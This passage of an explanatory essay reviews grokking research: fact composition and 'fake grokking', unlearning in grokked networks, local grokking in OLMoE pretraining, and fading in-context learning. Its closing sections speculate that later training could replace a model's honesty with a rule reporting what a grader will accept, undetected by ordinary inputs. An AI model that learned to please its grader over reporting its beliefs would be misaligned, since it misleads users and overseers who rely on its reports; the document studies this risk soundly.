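In modular addition, the rule can replace every stored answer, but a language model has to keep much of what it memorizes because no rule gives a person's year of birth. Experiments outside arithmetic show what can happen to stored information when the task still requires it. In some of them, the network ends up relying on a less general mechanism instead of the more general one.

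### Combining memorized facts

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), He, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the He and colleagues who studied modulus 23) trained networks on questions such as "When was Barack's wife born?" To answer, a network has to retrieve the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge between the two facts, but the question doesn't name her.

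The experiment used 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities. The network trained on every fact separately, but the training questions that combined facts used only 95 percent of them. The test questions combined the other 2,000 facts, which the network had learned only separately.

The network was a transformer that uses the same weights in successive layers. In an ordinary transformer, the early layers may find the bridge, but the later layers haven't learned to look up a fact from it. With shared weights, the facts are available at every depth.

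He and colleagues decoded which entity the middle layers represented. Performance on the training set leveled off at around 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct bridge entity began to appear consistently on test questions, but the final answers became reliable only after about a million steps.

He and colleagues then added training questions that paired each held-out fact with a familiar one, in both positions. Within 300,000 steps, the network represented the correct bridge in its middle layers whenever it answered a test question correctly, so it reached the same reasoning path without a long delay. Even before grokking, networks used this path on questions about familiar facts. The researchers conclude that grokking fits memorized facts into an existing reasoning path. The network keeps the facts because the path needs them as inputs.

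Decoding a bridge from a layer doesn't prove that the network uses it, so two networks could pass this test and still compute their answers differently. The experiment also didn't measure whether the network memorized complete answers to its combined training questions and later lost them. Those memorized answers, rather than the separate facts, would be the closest equivalent of the memorizing circuit in modular addition.

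In another version of the experiment, the added questions used held-out facts only in the second position. Test accuracy still rose late, but the middle layers didn't contain the bridge. This result, which He and colleagues call fake grokking, shows that a network can produce a grokking curve with the wrong mechanism. They then trained both kinds of network on 2,000 new facts. Networks with the bridge path could often use a new fact immediately in the first position but failed when it came second. The fake-grokked networks memorized the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

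These results apply to transformers with shared weights, and He and colleagues say that they may not extend to ordinary ones.

### Removing chosen data from a trained network

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a network without retraining it from scratch. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, tested whether unlearning works better after grokking. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tried to make them forget 15 or 50 percent of the images in two classes.

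One unlearning method, SCRUB, keeps the network's outputs close to the original on the images it should retain and pushes them away from the original on the images it should forget. These are the average accuracies of a ResNet, a common type of image network, before and after it was told to forget 15 percent:

| Images | Early-stopped network, before → after | Grokked network, before → after |
|---|---|---|
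| To forget | 86.3% → 85.4% | 100% → 79.5% |
| To retain | 79.3% → 78.5% | 100% → 89.7% |
| New | 73.7% → 73.1% | 80.7% → 81.9% |

The grokked network's accuracy on the images to forget fell to about its accuracy on new images, roughly as expected if it had never seen them. The early-stopped network barely changed. But the grokked network also lost 10 points on the images it should have retained, so this case doesn't support Liang and Li's claim that grokked networks suffer smaller drops on retained images. With another method, which adds noise to the weights that matter most for the unwanted images, the grokked network dropped to 80.4 percent accuracy on those images but kept 99.4 percent on the rest.

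Liang and Li explain the difference by comparing gradients. If the gradients for two groups of images point in the same direction, a training step that makes the network forget one group also damages what it learned about the other. The cosine similarity between the gradients, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.999 in the early-stopped ResNet and 0.426 in the grokked one.

However, the early-stopped network had learned only 79 percent of the images to retain, so it hadn't memorized its training set. The comparison doesn't isolate the step from memorization to generalization, and the lower similarity could come from fitting each image more closely. Liang and Li got better evidence by applying a simpler unlearning method to a series of ResNet checkpoints. Accuracy on the two groups of images was similar early in training but clearly different after the late rise in test accuracy.

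They also trained Phi-1.5, a small language model, on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The model didn't grok as a whole, so they labeled individual examples "locally grokked" if the loss on them hardly fell between epoch 20 and epoch 100. After unlearning 50 of these examples, a score for how easily their text can be extracted fell from 0.597 to 0.344. For examples learned later, it fell only to 0.518. This shows that examples learned early can be easier to remove, but it isn't evidence about grokking, since the label doesn't depend on performance on unseen examples.

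Unlearning removes information deliberately, whereas weight decay removes it as a side effect. If grokking does make stored information easier to separate, later training could also remove a behavior that developers wanted to keep, without visibly damaging others.

### Grokking during pretraining

Pretraining is the main stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights that went through its training text roughly once. They counted a passage as memorized when the loss on it became low and stayed near its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on math, code, common sense and chemistry.

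Different passages reached a low loss at different times, and benchmark scores improved later. Math and code needed many more memorized passages than the other subjects before scores rose. Li and colleagues describe this as "local" grokking, in which each group of data has its own delay, rather than a single shift from memorization to generalization across the whole model.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. After the loss on a group of passages leveled off, the passages' routes through the experts became more similar, especially in the early layers, although the routes in the last layer became more varied. This suggests that the model was processing related passages in a more general way.

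The evidence for grokking itself is weaker. A low loss on a passage doesn't prove that the model stored it, and Li and colleagues point out that the loss can level off before the model has trained on it. They also grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which guarantees that each group's accuracy rises around that time. The experiment didn't measure whether any memorizing circuit shrank.

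### When the more general mechanism loses

In-context learning is the ability to use examples in the input without changing any weights. A network can label a new picture by finding a similar one in its input and copying that picture's label. If the labels never change during training, it can also recall the label from its weights. Copying from the input is more general, because it works for labels that the network has never seen with those pictures.

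Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on a task they could solve either by in-context learning or by recalling stored labels. Each input contained eight labeled drawings of written characters and a ninth to label. To test in-context learning, they randomly relabeled the characters as 0 or 1, so stored labels were useless.

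In-context learning appeared first and then slowly faded, while the training loss kept falling and the network relied more on stored labels. Most runs lasted up to 50 million steps. An earlier experiment with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. Singh and colleagues describe the change as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking.

These networks trained without weight decay. When the researchers added a penalty on large weights, in-context learning lasted for as long as they trained, and the use of stored labels faded instead. Too strong a penalty made in-context learning fade again. Varma and colleagues suggest that the main effect occurs because in-context learning is the more efficient mechanism. If so, the result supports their account of grokking and shows how much the training settings affect which mechanism lasts. Penalizing the neuron layers,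 where earlier work had found stored information, helped preserve in-context learning, but penalizing only the attention layers didn't.

The reason stored labels win without a penalty is less certain. Singh and colleagues suspect that attention can't match pictures perfectly, and that cross-entropy loss therefore keeps rewarding the more exact answers that stored labels can give.

In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined what happened to the losing circuit. They used a transformer with two attention layers, and each input included two labeled drawings. The network's final strategy was a hybrid in which it recalled the correct label from its weights but could use that label only if it appeared somewhere in the input.

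Swapping the labels of the two drawings showed which strategy determined the answer, because in-context learning gives the swapped label, whereas the hybrid gives the label from training. The strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training inputs, and control shifted gradually from in-context learning to the hybrid.

The second layer hardly changed during this shift. Putting its final weights into earlier checkpoints barely affected the network's behavior, except at the very start of training. In the first layer, the attention heads switched from attending to the previous item to attending to their own position. Although the new circuit reused much of the old one, the trained network no longer followed the swapped labels at all.

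The surviving parts can also make a lost behavior easier to relearn. A new network learned very slowly on a task that only in-context learning could solve, but it learned quickly when given the second layer and output weights from the end of the earlier run.

In-context learning persisted when one of the labeled drawings was identical to the one to be classified, which made matching easier. This was also true in the 12-layer transformers, where in-context learning showed no sign of decline during the run. The mechanism that develops first can therefore remain dominant if the competing mechanism has no lasting advantage.

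The evidence from large language models is more limited. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of when in-context learning emerges and disappears, and produced similar behavior in a large language model by fine-tuning it on different collections of prompts. This shows that training data can shift the balance between in-context and in-weight learning in a large model, but not that in-context learning fades during ordinary pretraining. Prakash and Martin's digits network also lost a general solution.

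### Would a disposition survive?

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as a language model's habit of admitting when it doesn't know something. None of these experiments tracked a disposition like this while further training reorganized the model's circuits, so predictions about what would happen to it have to rely on analogy.

The argument for expecting a learned disposition to be lost is that the network's arbitrary answers on unseen addition pairs disappeared because nothing in training preserved them. A model's honesty might similarly depend on many narrow habits, such as reporting a failed test or admitting that it hasn't read a document. If later training rewards only finished tasks, a more general mechanism for finishing tasks could replace those habits without computing whether a statement is true. The model would perform just as well on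 its training tasks, but nothing would keep it honest in other situations. The swapped-label test can detect this kind of change, which ordinary training inputs can't because both strategies give the same answers on them.

The argument for expecting survival is that training strengthens general circuits more than narrow ones. A circuit that helps with one example is strengthened only when that example comes up, and updates for other examples can damage it in between. A circuit that helps with a thousand examples is strengthened by all of them. If many honest habits share something, training could merge them into a single mechanism that does what each of them did and also works in new situations. Modular addition partly supports this argument, because the network still answered the training pairs correctly after a different circuit took over producing those answers.

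The survival argument gives a reason to expect a general rule, but it leaves open the main question, which is what that rule would compute. Suppose a grader rewards honest answers and can check some of them. The model could learn to report what it believes, or to report what the grader will accept. The two rules agree wherever the grader's check is accurate and can differ everywhere else. In fake grokking, a small example of the same problem, networks answered the original test questions correctly and failed only when they had to combine new facts with old ones.

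Efficiency doesn't settle the matter either, because there is no general reason why the honest rule should be the more efficient one.

### How dispositions differ from memorized answers

The loss may reinforce a disposition much more than a memorized answer, because a disposition can affect many inputs and a memorized answer concerns only one. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 training examples, an exception survived only if the decay strength α was below 0.004.

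Suppose a disposition adds 50 to the squared norm, compared with 1 for an exception, and lowers the loss by 2 on each example that calls for it:

| Examples that call for the disposition | Reduction in average loss | Survives if α is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| 0 | 0 | never |

With 100 relevant examples, the disposition is more likely to survive than a single memorized exception, but with 10 it is less likely. Its survival depends on how often training examples require it, not on how many situations it could apply to. These numbers are invented, and a real disposition might also survive because other circuits use the same weights. It could persist in common situations and disappear in rare ones, which a single memorized answer can't do.

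Training data also changes more for a language model than in a standard grokking experiment, because developers usually pretrain the model on general text and then train it on other data to shape its behavior. Ungrokking, in which a network lost a general rule after its training set changed, may therefore be a closer comparison than grokking. But the new training set in that experiment was only a subset of the old one, whereas later training of a language model can reward quite different behavior.

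Large models also have circuits of many degrees of generality. Varma and colleagues say their explanation of the sharp transition depends on two distinct groups of circuits, with none in between. In realistic models, they expect many kinds of circuit that vary widely in learning speed and efficiency. Efficiency is also harder to define in those models, because individual circuits don't fit the training data perfectly. With such a range of circuits, a model's honesty could shift gradually from one mechanism to another, without a sudden change in behavior to reveal it.

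Language models also repeat their training data far less than grokking networks do. By the end of cleanup, Nanda and colleagues' main network had trained on each pair about 14,000 times. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *Train Smarter, Not Longer* that most language models before 2024 trained on their text only once. Developers now repeat high-quality text more often, but a common guideline is four passes, and the developers of OLMo 3 limited repetition to between four and seven passes.

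When text is rarely repeated, a model can forget it without a generalizing circuit replacing a memorizing one. Zuo and colleagues trained a model with 100 million weights on 500 billion tokens (pieces of text) without repeating any of the data. They measured how much lower its loss was on text it had already seen than on new text. This advantage peaked after about 0.15 billion further tokens and had largely faded after 1 to 5 billion. The pattern was the same early and late in training, so the model didn't get better at retaining individual passages as it became more capable.

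Training on other text was enough to make the stored passages fade, and no rule had to replace them. A disposition that depends on a few early examples could fade in the same way unless later training keeps reinforcing it. But Zuo and colleagues used a model that is very small by current standards, and they measured memory for passages, which may fade faster than a habit that many passages support.
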